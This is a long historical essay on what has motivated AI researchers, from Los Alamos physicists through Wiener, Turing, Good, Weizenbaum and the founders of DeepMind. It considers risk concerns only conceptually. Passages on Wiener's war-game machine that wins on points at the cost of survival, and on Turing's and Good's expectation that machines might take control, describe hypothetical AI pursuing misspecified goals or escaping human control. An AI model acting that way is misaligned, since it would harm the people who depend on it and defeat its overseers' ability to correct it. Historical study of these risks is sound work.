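# Why AI researchers do their work: curiosity, ambition and concern about risk, and what these have meant for safety and ethics

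## The motives at issue and how they can be known

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the effort to build computer systems that can do things people use intelligence to do, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing software. It became an academic field in the middle of the twentieth century, and much of it now goes on inside companies. Researchers give different reasons for doing it. Some want to understand how thinking works, some hope to make a famous discovery, and some say they took up the subject because they fear where it could lead. Their reasons matter to everyone else because laws and managers leave many decisions to researchers, including which problem to work on, what to test before release, whether to publish and when to refuse work.

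### Curiosity, ambition, concern and their rivals

Curiosity is the wish to understand or solve something for its own sake. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rogelberg (2025) in an interview for *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* that curiosity drives AI researchers. Scientific ambition is the wish to be the one who makes a discovery, with the standing that follows. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since both keep people working late. The difference shows when a competitor publishes the answer first, which satisfies a researcher's curiosity but frustrates her ambition.

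Concern about risk is a researcher's worry that their work, or the whole field, may cause serious harm. The harm ranges from a hiring program treating job applicants unfairly to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

Other motives could also explain what researchers do. Money is the obvious one, and another is the need to keep a job and get the next. People also act out of loyalty to colleagues, an employer or a country, or because they want to win a race or at least stop someone else from winning it.

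Researchers have tried to measure how such motives mix. Lam (2010), in *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization*, used three labels from earlier work, "puzzle" (the satisfaction of solving problems), "ribbon" (reputation and career) and "gold" (money). She interviewed 36 scientists and surveyed 735 at five British research universities, asking why they took part in commercial activities. Most were motivated by reputation and career, and used commercial work to raise resources for their research. Many enjoyed solving the commercial problems, while a much smaller share called personal gain important. Scientists who believed in keeping science separate from business mostly treated commerce as a means to academic standing, while those most comfortable in business were motivated by both the puzzle and the money. Nearly half fell somewhere between these groups.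 Two professors might therefore do the same commercial work for different reasons, which an observer could not infer from the work alone.

Lam's respondents were British academics, so the modest role money played for them is a poor guide to engineers at a company that sells AI. Her three labels also don't obviously cover the wish to prevent harm, although some of her in-between group spoke of wanting to do good. But her use of self-determination theory, a school of social psychology, does carry over in one respect. The theory holds that people who begin a task for an outside reward can come to do it for its own sake once they adopt its values, so a researcher's motive for doing a job may change over time.

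### Oppenheimer's remark

AI researchers who discuss their own motives often borrow a sentence from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the atomic bomb. He said it under questioning at a closed hearing on his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission had suspended the clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after the four-week hearing the following spring, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

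One matter before the hearing was Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 a committee of scientists he chaired had advised the government against an all-out effort to build it. By early 1951 physicists had a far more promising design. Oppenheimer declined to guess what the committee would have advised had it known in 1949 what it learned later, but he could hardly imagine that its report would have had the same tone. He offered a general judgement: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". People argue about what to do with it, he said, only after the technical success. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb, which, as he remembered it, nobody had opposed making.

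According to the remark, people find an elegant solution, build it, and start to reflect only once the device exists. By then it is too late to ask whether to build it, and only questions of use and control remain. More troublingly, if a better hydrogen bomb design would have softened the committee's report, then its objections in 1949 rested partly on how unattractive that year's design was.

Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave, without recommending it. He was also defending himself before a board that held his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him, and it suited him to present that opposition as a technical judgement that new facts had made outdated. People who repeat the sentence leave out most of this. *Sweet Surrender*, a 2023 piece in the newsletter NextDraft, reports that Hinton used to paraphrase the sentence. It presents the sentence as a comment on "an atomic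 weapon" and doesn't mention the hydrogen bomb or the hearing.

### Four ways a motive can bear on safety

Curiosity can keep people from thinking about consequences, as Oppenheimer said. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. He later asked why others had stayed, and reports in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. His colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations would prove correct, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.

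Researchers can also see the consequences of their work but believe that worrying about them is a job for others, such as politicians, managers or the public. They can think this way without being fascinated by the problem they are working on. Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies*, a review of a memoir by the Los Alamos physicist Robert Serber, places him among the scientists who held this view.

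Curiosity can support safety, because safety problems can themselves be interesting. Nobody fully understands what goes on inside a large neural network, and some researchers try to find out because they enjoy the puzzle, whether or not they worry about what they will find.

Finally, fear of a dangerous technology can become a reason to build it. Time's *National Affairs* quotes Luis Alvarez, a physicist who testified at the Oppenheimer hearing, as wanting the hydrogen bomb because "if we did not do it, some day we might wake up" to news of a Soviet one. Rotblat had reasoned similarly about Germany. He thought the Allies needed an atomic bomb so they could threaten to retaliate, and that this threat would keep anyone from using one.

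A person's motives can change during a project. By Rotblat's account, many of the scientists at Los Alamos had come because of the German threat, but after it disappeared they stayed out of curiosity to see the test. A laboratory set up in response to a danger may likewise continue for reasons unrelated to that danger.

### Ethics review, foresight, guardrails and safety research

In ethics review, people outside a project examine its possible harms before anyone funds, publishes or releases the work. The reviewers may sit on a university board, a conference committee or a company panel. Because they have not spent years on the problem, they can ask questions that a researcher absorbed in it might put off.

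Foresight is the attempt to work out, during research, how people may use the results and what may go wrong. It is difficult partly because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Foresight depends more on the researcher's own motives than ethics review does, because often nobody else is there to do it. *That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists, who generally said that considering unintended consequences was important but rarely did it. The main obstacles they described were the lack of any formal process and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and publication. People explaining their own omissions have some reason to blame the system, but if they are right, career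 pressure stands in the way and more concern alone would change little.

Guardrails are rules or technical limits meant to keep the development and use of AI safe. Examples include a law that requires tests before release and a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon. Once in place, guardrails constrain people whatever their motives, but someone must first want them enough to create them and accept any delay or lost sales.

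Safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable. It includes alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. People usually contrast it with capabilities research, whose main aim is to make systems able to do more, but one piece of work can be both. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it easier to control and also easier to sell. A researcher who says she works on safety is therefore telling us her purpose, not necessarily the effect of her work.

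### What each kind of evidence can show

Stated motives are what people say moves them, while revealed motives are those we infer from choices that require them to give something up. We can be wrong about both, and it helps to know in advance which errors are likely.

Later recollections give people's reasons as they remember weighing them, which an outsider could rarely reconstruct, and can even include admissions. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a 1985 passage in which Rotblat writes that he worked out his rationale for the bomb "gradually" and "convinced" himself of it, which is close to saying that the wish to do the research came first. But he was writing four decades later, after Hiroshima and the arms race, and hindsight can make people remember more foreboding than they felt at the time. Recollections can also be self-flattering. Rotblat says that scientists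 with a social conscience were a minority at Los Alamos and that the majority had no moral scruples, which puts him in the more admirable group. He told the story slightly differently in an interview published by the National Security Archive. In the interview, his colleagues thought they would perhaps leave the project after the test, while in the written version they meant to join the debate. The two accounts agree on the curiosity, but both come from Rotblat.

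Documents written at the time are free of hindsight and can correct later recollections. Two members of Oppenheimer's committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote on 30 October 1949 that the hydrogen bomb was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Senator Bourke Hickenlooper complained that the committee had strayed into morals. Oppenheimer told a congressional committee in January 1950 that the United States would be badly off against a Soviet hydrogen bomb even if it had its own. The objections were therefore moral and strategic as well as technical, though Oppenheimer's 1954 remark hardly suggests this. We cannot tell from the 1949 documents whether these objections would have held up against a more technically appealing design.

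People also write for an audience, and sometimes they deliberately give a false reason. When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there forbade him to discuss why, and they agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A historian with only the official explanation of 1944 would get his motive wrong. Rotblat's own notes and letters might have helped, but the box that held them disappeared on a train to New York. Even a word-for-word transcript can be inaccurate or incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* includes an example of a sentence that the stenographer misheard, and the public had to wait sixty years for the passages that the government had cut.

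Surveys, such as the one that University College London ran among AI researchers, can show how common a view is because they put the same questions to many people, but the results depend on who answers. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint the letter they sent, before Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, inviting the field's hundred most-cited people to answer their questionnaire. They warn in it that the results will reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and they ask even those who think the exercise futile to reply. The problem is self-selection, which means that people who care about a subject are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. In this case, the letter also told them that the answers would go into a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle.

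The wording of a question matters as much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since less capable systems might cause a catastrophe. But the 77% figure establishes little about anyone's motives, because agreeing that researchers should be concerned doesn't commit respondents to doing anything in their own work.

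Interviews let the interviewer ask why people do their work, and let them qualify their answers. They are slow, so studies that use them tend to be small. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people, including nine academics, seven researchers at frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models) and two people from nonprofits. In 18 of the transcripts, participants said that using AI to automate AI research would amplify every other risk from the technology. The interviews are useful for learning how insiders reason, but they are too small a sample to show what nonprofit or laboratory staff in general believe. Interviewees also have a reputation to protect, and they can easily sound thoughtful about danger when someone has come to ask them about it.

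A choice that requires giving something up is harder to fake than a survey answer. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied biologists finishing their postdoctoral training, many of whom held several job offers at once. Firms that let employees publish offered on average 25% less. The result appears only when Stern compares offers made to the same person. A likely reason is that the ablest candidates attract both higher pay and more freedom, which hides the trade-off when offers to different people are compared. A quarter of a salary is a lot to give up, but the sacrifice does not identify the motive. A biologist might make it out of curiosity, out of ambition for the standing that publications bring, or because publications keep a later university post within reach.

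Rotblat's departure had serious consequences for him. The security service produced a dossier that made him out to be a Soviet spy, and he afterwards gave up his line of research for medical physics. That he bore these consequences is good evidence that the German threat really had been his reason for building the bomb. The same difficulty arises with the people who stayed, whose motives are harder to judge. Some, he says, agreed that the project should have stopped but kept silent for fear of harming their careers. Others had no scruples at all, and because both groups stayed, a list of resignations would not distinguish them.

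## What the founders of the field wanted and feared, 1947 to 1985

Rotblat left Los Alamos once he no longer saw a need for the bomb. After the war, scientists working on computers and automatic control faced similar choices, and several wrote down their hopes and fears while the machines were still primitive.

### Wiener's refusal and his warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent part of the Second World War working on a device to predict an aircraft's path so that gunners could hit it. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) traces how Wiener came to see this predictor as a model of the enemy's mind, then of the Allied gunner, and finally as the basis of a new science. He called this science cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

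After the war, a guided missile researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener (1947) published his refusal in *A Scientist Rebels*. He thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown him that giving out scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that the atomic scientists had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it.

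Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper from the government, so his protest was only "pro forma". His promise for the future could require a greater sacrifice, since he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a comment in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. He also thought it unusual, because most scientists seemed content with their new public esteem and unexpected pay rises.

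Wiener knew that when one scientist refuses to do some work, others can still do it. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that those who had built the new science were in an uncomfortable moral position, because suppressing it would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He preferred to inform the public and to keep his own work in fields far from war. He also tried to warn the workers whom automation would affect. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) told the head of the American car workers' union that he had repeatedly tried to reach the unions because the consequences of automatic machinery seemed so great.

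By 1960 Wiener was worried about the machines themselves as well as the people who used them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program from IBM. The program gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained or lost, and chose the move that scored highest. It also reviewed past games and changed the weights to match those that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen.

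Wiener argued that people might need longer to understand such a machine's behaviour than the machine needed to finish its task. An off switch would then be of little help, because nobody would know in time to use it. He gave the example of a bottle factory run by a program for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a more serious example, engineers use war games to train a machine for nuclear war, since nobody could gather enough experience of actual nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

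Wiener concluded that people who use a machine whose actions are fast and irrevocable had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is an early statement of the alignment problem. He also thought that intelligence and obedience conflict, as they did in the clever Greek slave who ended up directing his Roman master.

The article ends with the scientist's duty. Wiener accepted the scientific creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but denied that this justified rushing to use every new power. He acknowledged that science develops over such long periods that one researcher sees only a small part of it, and that looking ahead is difficult. He still wanted researchers to use their full imagination to work out where their methods might lead. Oppenheimer had described colleagues who left such questions until after they had succeeded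 technically.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program and lost to it, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules.

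Samuel was right that a checkers program wants nothing, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having wants. The bottle factory does its damage by carrying out an instruction exactly. This problem can arise even with Samuel's subsidiary intentions, since a programmer can write down a goal and the rules for pursuing it without foreseeing every step that follows. The two men's real disagreement was about responsibility. If everything a machine does comes from a person's instructions, then warnings about machines distract from human error.

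Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still thought so two decades later, when he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) praised a paper of about 1952 in which Wiener expected little harm from computers, but complained that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel thought those fears had turned out largely unjustified, and that people who shared them did science a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

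The same drafts contain a better explanation of why Wiener changed his mind. According to Samuel, Wiener was complacent in 1952 because he believed that computers would always be far less complex than brains. By 1960 he had seen a program learn to beat its author, which gave him a reason to worry more. Samuel noted that new chips had since narrowed the gap with the brain, and supposed that they would have worried Wiener even more. The world had come to no great harm by 1981, which is evidence against any fear of imminent disaster but weaker evidence against Wiener's main argument, which was about machines too fast for people to correct. Samuel had reasons to resent the attack, since he had spent years on his program and had worked for a company that sold computers, but those reasons don't make his reply wrong.

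### Why Turing was not deterred

Nine years before Wiener, the British mathematician Alan Turing had reached a stronger conclusion. Turing, who had described a universal computing machine in 1936, gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) as a talk for a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. He expected machines to outstrip people quickly once they could think. They would not die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

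Turing kept working on machine intelligence all the same, perhaps partly because he thought the danger was far away. In a separate BBC talk on 15 May 1951 he called it "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Someone who thought the danger might be centuries away had little reason to stop work on machines that could not yet play a good game of chess. *Mocking AI Panic*, a later article, presents this estimate and the remark about control as if they came from one speech, though the two talks are consistent with each other.

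Turing was also curious. His May talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), ended with the hope that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think. Someone who expected to lose control of the machine could still have this motive, because building it would have answered the question even if it later took over.

It is uncertain how seriously Turing meant the warning. According to *Irony with a Point*, a study of the passage, he was aiming at intellectuals, who would fear for their jobs, and his mention of Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* also suggests some mischief. But he was serious about the technical premise. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares his May talk with those of two colleagues. The physicist Douglas Hartree held that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Max Newman,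 who had started the Manchester computer project, had reservations about Hartree's view, and Turing rejected it because programmers may give orders without knowing what will follow from them. Wiener based his warning on the same point, which Turing mostly found interesting.

### Good's argument for building the machine soon

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, saw the prospect as a reason to hurry. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again,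 and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first steps follow from the definition, but the intelligence explosion depends on the further assumption that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get smarter, progress slows. Good treated the explosion as beyond question. He also thought that a machine of only human ability would be uneconomical, since people can already produce human brains by having children, but that for perhaps twice the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent.

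The argument for an explosion does not support the separate claim about survival. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* suggests that Good saw more dangers, including the nuclear arms race, than unaided human thought could handle. The piece is an extract from a book by Barrat based partly on talks with Good's friends. The condition about docility is also circular. People are to learn from the machine how to control it, but they have no reason to trust its advice unless it is already under some control.

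Good had seen the danger before he wrote the paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) said that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He didn't explain how. The later paper is mainly about how intelligence works. According to its table of contents, the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of more than fifty pages, and most of the rest deals with meaning, memory and assemblies of brain cells.

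Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind. When Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted a short biography of himself, written in the third person. In it he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by machines, and wrote that "we are lemmings". Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend, who had already told him from memory that Good had changed his mind.

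The report is credible because it gives a specific quotation from Good's own text, although it depends on one private copy. Good only suspected that he had been wrong. He had mentioned extermination as early as 1959, so the change was that he became less confident people would keep control. He was 82 and retired, so he sacrificed nothing by changing his mind, and he had no more work for the change to affect.

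### What the Dartmouth proposal left out

The field began with little of this worry, as the proposal that gave AI its name shows. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their *Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* rested on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four men wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and "improve themselves".

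The proposal covers computers, language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction and creativity. It contains nothing about who would use the results, what harm they might do or how anyone would control a machine that improved itself. The four did list self-improvement as a topic, and wrote that they had seen some schemes for it that deserved further study. Good later based his predictions about the fate of humanity on the same idea.

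This silence is weak evidence of what the four men privately thought. They were applying for a grant, which gave them a reason to write about what they could achieve, and they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. The silence does show that neither the conventions of a research proposal nor the funder required them to discuss consequences, even when they expected to succeed quickly. McCarthy later recalled, in a review of a book on the history of AI, that he chose the new name partly to avoid cybernetics, because he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. He also had technical reasons, since he thought cybernetics concentrated too much on feedback, but the choice separated the new field from Wiener, who had thought most about its dangers.

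### Weizenbaum's case and McCarthy's answer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published his program ELIZA in 1966. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, a role that suited it because a therapist can answer a statement with a question without knowing anything about the subject.

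In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described how people reacted to his conversational program, ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Others accused him of spying when he suggested recording their conversations with it. Some psychiatrists proposed automatic therapy that could handle hundreds of patients an hour. He concluded that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His anecdotes don't establish this, since people may want privacy for what they type without believing that a program understands them. They do show that people will confide in a program even when they know how simple it is.

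Weizenbaum also wrote about programmers' motives. In the computer rooms he had seen young men who worked for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch and slept on cots beside the machine. He called them "compulsive programmers" and wrote that they used problems as an excuse to be with the computer, whereas professional programmers wanted to solve the problem. He compared them to gamblers. He thought they were attracted by power over a small world whose laws they had made themselves.

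This compulsion differs from curiosity, because Weizenbaum's programmer patches his program without trying to understand it. If the portrait is accurate, someone can be completely absorbed in technical work, learn little from it and hardly consider its effects. But Weizenbaum didn't count such programmers or interview them systematically, so the portrait can't show how common they were, let alone what motivated the researchers who led the field.

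His main claim was that computers ought not to do some things, even if they can. He rejected projects that he thought should disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. He thought it wrong for computers to replace people in work that requires respect, understanding and love, such as psychotherapy, or to be given tasks that demand wisdom, such as a judge's. He also opposed projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, unless they met a pressing need that nothing else could meet. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it much easier for governments to listen to telephone calls.

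McCarthy, by then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, replied the same year in a review titled *An Unreasonable Book*. He called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that when moralising is "both vehement and vague, it invites authoritarian abuse". He argued that a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce one. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, a question Weizenbaum thought obscene. He stood by the question, but added that we might be able to tell the computer only eventually.

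McCarthy was right to reject disgust as a test. Many useful things disgust people, including surgery, and a rule against whatever disgusts civilised people gives great power to whoever decides who is civilised. McCarthy's own test for therapy is better because researchers can check whether patients recover, and can also check for the dependence and deception that worried Weizenbaum.

Weizenbaum's objection to irreversible side effects still holds after McCarthy's review, because it depends on reasons that others can examine. One example was speech recognition, which he expected to be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford it. He was wrong about that, since ordinary telephones now have it, but he was right that a machine that transcribes speech removes a practical limit on surveillance, the number of people needed to listen. His warning about judges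 also holds in part. Even if a computer could learn everything a judge knows, a society might still want a person to be accountable for the sentence, and McCarthy's question about knowledge doesn't settle that.

### Military money and the first organised objections

Weizenbaum had asked why the government was paying for research on speech recognition, and learned that the Navy hoped to control ships by voice. The military had funded computing from the start. According to Jones, the Manchester machine that Turing used was also available to Britain's first atomic bomb project. In the United States, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later called DARPA, became the main funder of the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford during the 1960s. At first it gave researchers wide freedom, so they could follow their curiosity without thinking much about weapons. From 1969, Congress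 pressed the department to fund only research with a direct military purpose.

DARPA made the purpose explicit in October 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend about 600 million dollars on AI and advanced computers over five years. The agency promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. The plan also mentioned defence against nuclear missiles, where commanders might have to decide so fast that they would rely almost completely on machines.

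Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group begun in 1981 by California researchers worried about nuclear war, objected to the Strategic Computing programme. Its members Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued in *Strategic Computing: An Assessment* (1984) that AI programs worked, if at all, only in narrow and well-understood settings, while war is full of events nobody has planned for. They also argued that engineers could not test a battle system under realistic conditions before it was used in war, and that faster weapons on one side would push the other to automate, leaving people on both sides less time to notice a mistake. Wiener had made much the same point about speed in 1960, but the group applied it to a specific programme with a budget and a schedule.

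Ornstein had helped build the hardware of DARPA's computer network, the forerunner of the internet, so the agency he was criticising had funded his own work. The members' objections were partly technical and partly moral, and it is hard to tell which came first, since people who dislike a weapon may be quicker to believe that it won't work. David Parnas, a software engineer, is a clearer case, because he had advised the Navy for years and had no general objection to military work. In June 1985 he resigned from a government panel on computing for missile defence, which paid its members 1,000 dollars a day, because he believed that nobody could ever trust the software. In one of the essays he submitted with his resignation, he rejected the hope that AI would solve the problem.

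## Building AI because it is dangerous: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2000 to 2021

Between 2000 and 2021, several people who thought AI might kill everyone founded organisations to build it, whereas Parnas had stopped working on a technology he distrusted. Their reasoning resembled Good's 1965 argument that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. They also thought that if someone was going to build such a machine anyway, a careful builder should build it first.

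### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, began as an enthusiast. In *Sites*, a post to a mailing list, he advertised a web page that gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to bring it about. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. It later became known for warning about AI, but it started as an attempt to speed up AI's development.

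In late 2002 Yudkowsky reversed his position. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that he looked back at designs he had proposed in 1997, worked out what they would have done, and concluded that they would have been fatal. He had already accepted that a powerful AI would have to be "Friendly", with goals that were good for people, but he had never really believed that the project could fail. He now decided to drop his plans to write code and to admit that he did not know how to build such a system safely.

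Yudkowsky gives two reasons why this was hard, both about motives. The first is status. In his experience, people working on AGI respected those who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write it once someone paid them, while anyone who said "I'm not ready" lost standing. Scientific ambition therefore worked against caution. The second is which failures researchers could imagine. When he urged them to put safety first, they answered that careless projects would then beat them. He suspected that they vividly feared seeing a rival in the headlines, but did not feel the same fear about making a mistake that killed everyone. He conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and that he used to give the same answer himself.

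He wrote the essay six years after changing his mind, and people tend to make such changes sound neater than they were. But the 1996 post confirms his original view, and he has kept to his new one. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he calls on governments to shut down all large training runs.

In 2008 Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who had just finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, disagreed with Yudkowsky in a comment below his essay. Legg argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose. In a later comment he added that such a group was unlikely to affect the future at all. He preferred a machine that would "only probably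 kill us" to one that almost certainly would, so he aimed to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". Another reader replied that arriving sooner has no value unless you know your plan leads somewhere good.

Most of the later dispute about the laboratories repeats this exchange. Legg assumed that more care makes disaster somewhat less likely, so a moderately careful winner is better than a careless one. Yudkowsky thought safety required such precision that anyone who did not know exactly how to achieve it would fail, whatever their intentions, in which case it hardly matters who wins.

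### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

Few prominent AI researchers shared either man's alarm. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell, but not Legg or Yudkowsky. After months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, made by splicing genes from different organisms.

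The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes three subgroups. One, on pace and control, reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and found overall scepticism about it and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Another, on nearer-term problems, looked at privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, and criminals or hostile governments who might use AI in malicious software. The third considered liability for an autonomous system's mistakes and the ethics of machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing.

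Despite their scepticism, the panellists supported some of the research that people worried about AI would have wanted. They called for more work on ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was.

The panel's members were comfortable largely because AI was advancing slowly. Horvitz and Selman say that AI researchers openly found their own progress somewhat disappointing. They contrast their meeting with that of 1975, when the biologists had just suspended some experiments and needed to decide quickly what to do. The urgency about AI came from outsiders, and the report mentions a book and a forthcoming film about the Singularity. The panel also had an interest in reassuring people, since frightening forecasts could harm the reputation of the field its members had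 built. Slow progress was still a real reason for calm, but it would no longer apply if progress sped up.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that its members saw no need for urgent action and felt that warnings from outside were too alarmist. He says a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the long-running programme of that name back to the panel.

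### Legg, Hassabis and the founding of DeepMind

Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011 he answered written questions from a blogger who was asking AI experts about risk. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided no catastrophe interrupted research. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said extinction would probably happen eventually, with technology playing a part. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

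Legg gave these numbers while building the technology himself, which he explained as a chicken and egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. On this view, making the technology safe requires building part of it first. He also thought awareness of the danger was too low, but warned that raising it could backfire, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

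His answers show that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but they don't prove that he co-founded DeepMind because of it. His thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines suggests he had been curious about the subject for years, and someone who finds a problem fascinating may also find good reasons to think that working on it is the safe choice.

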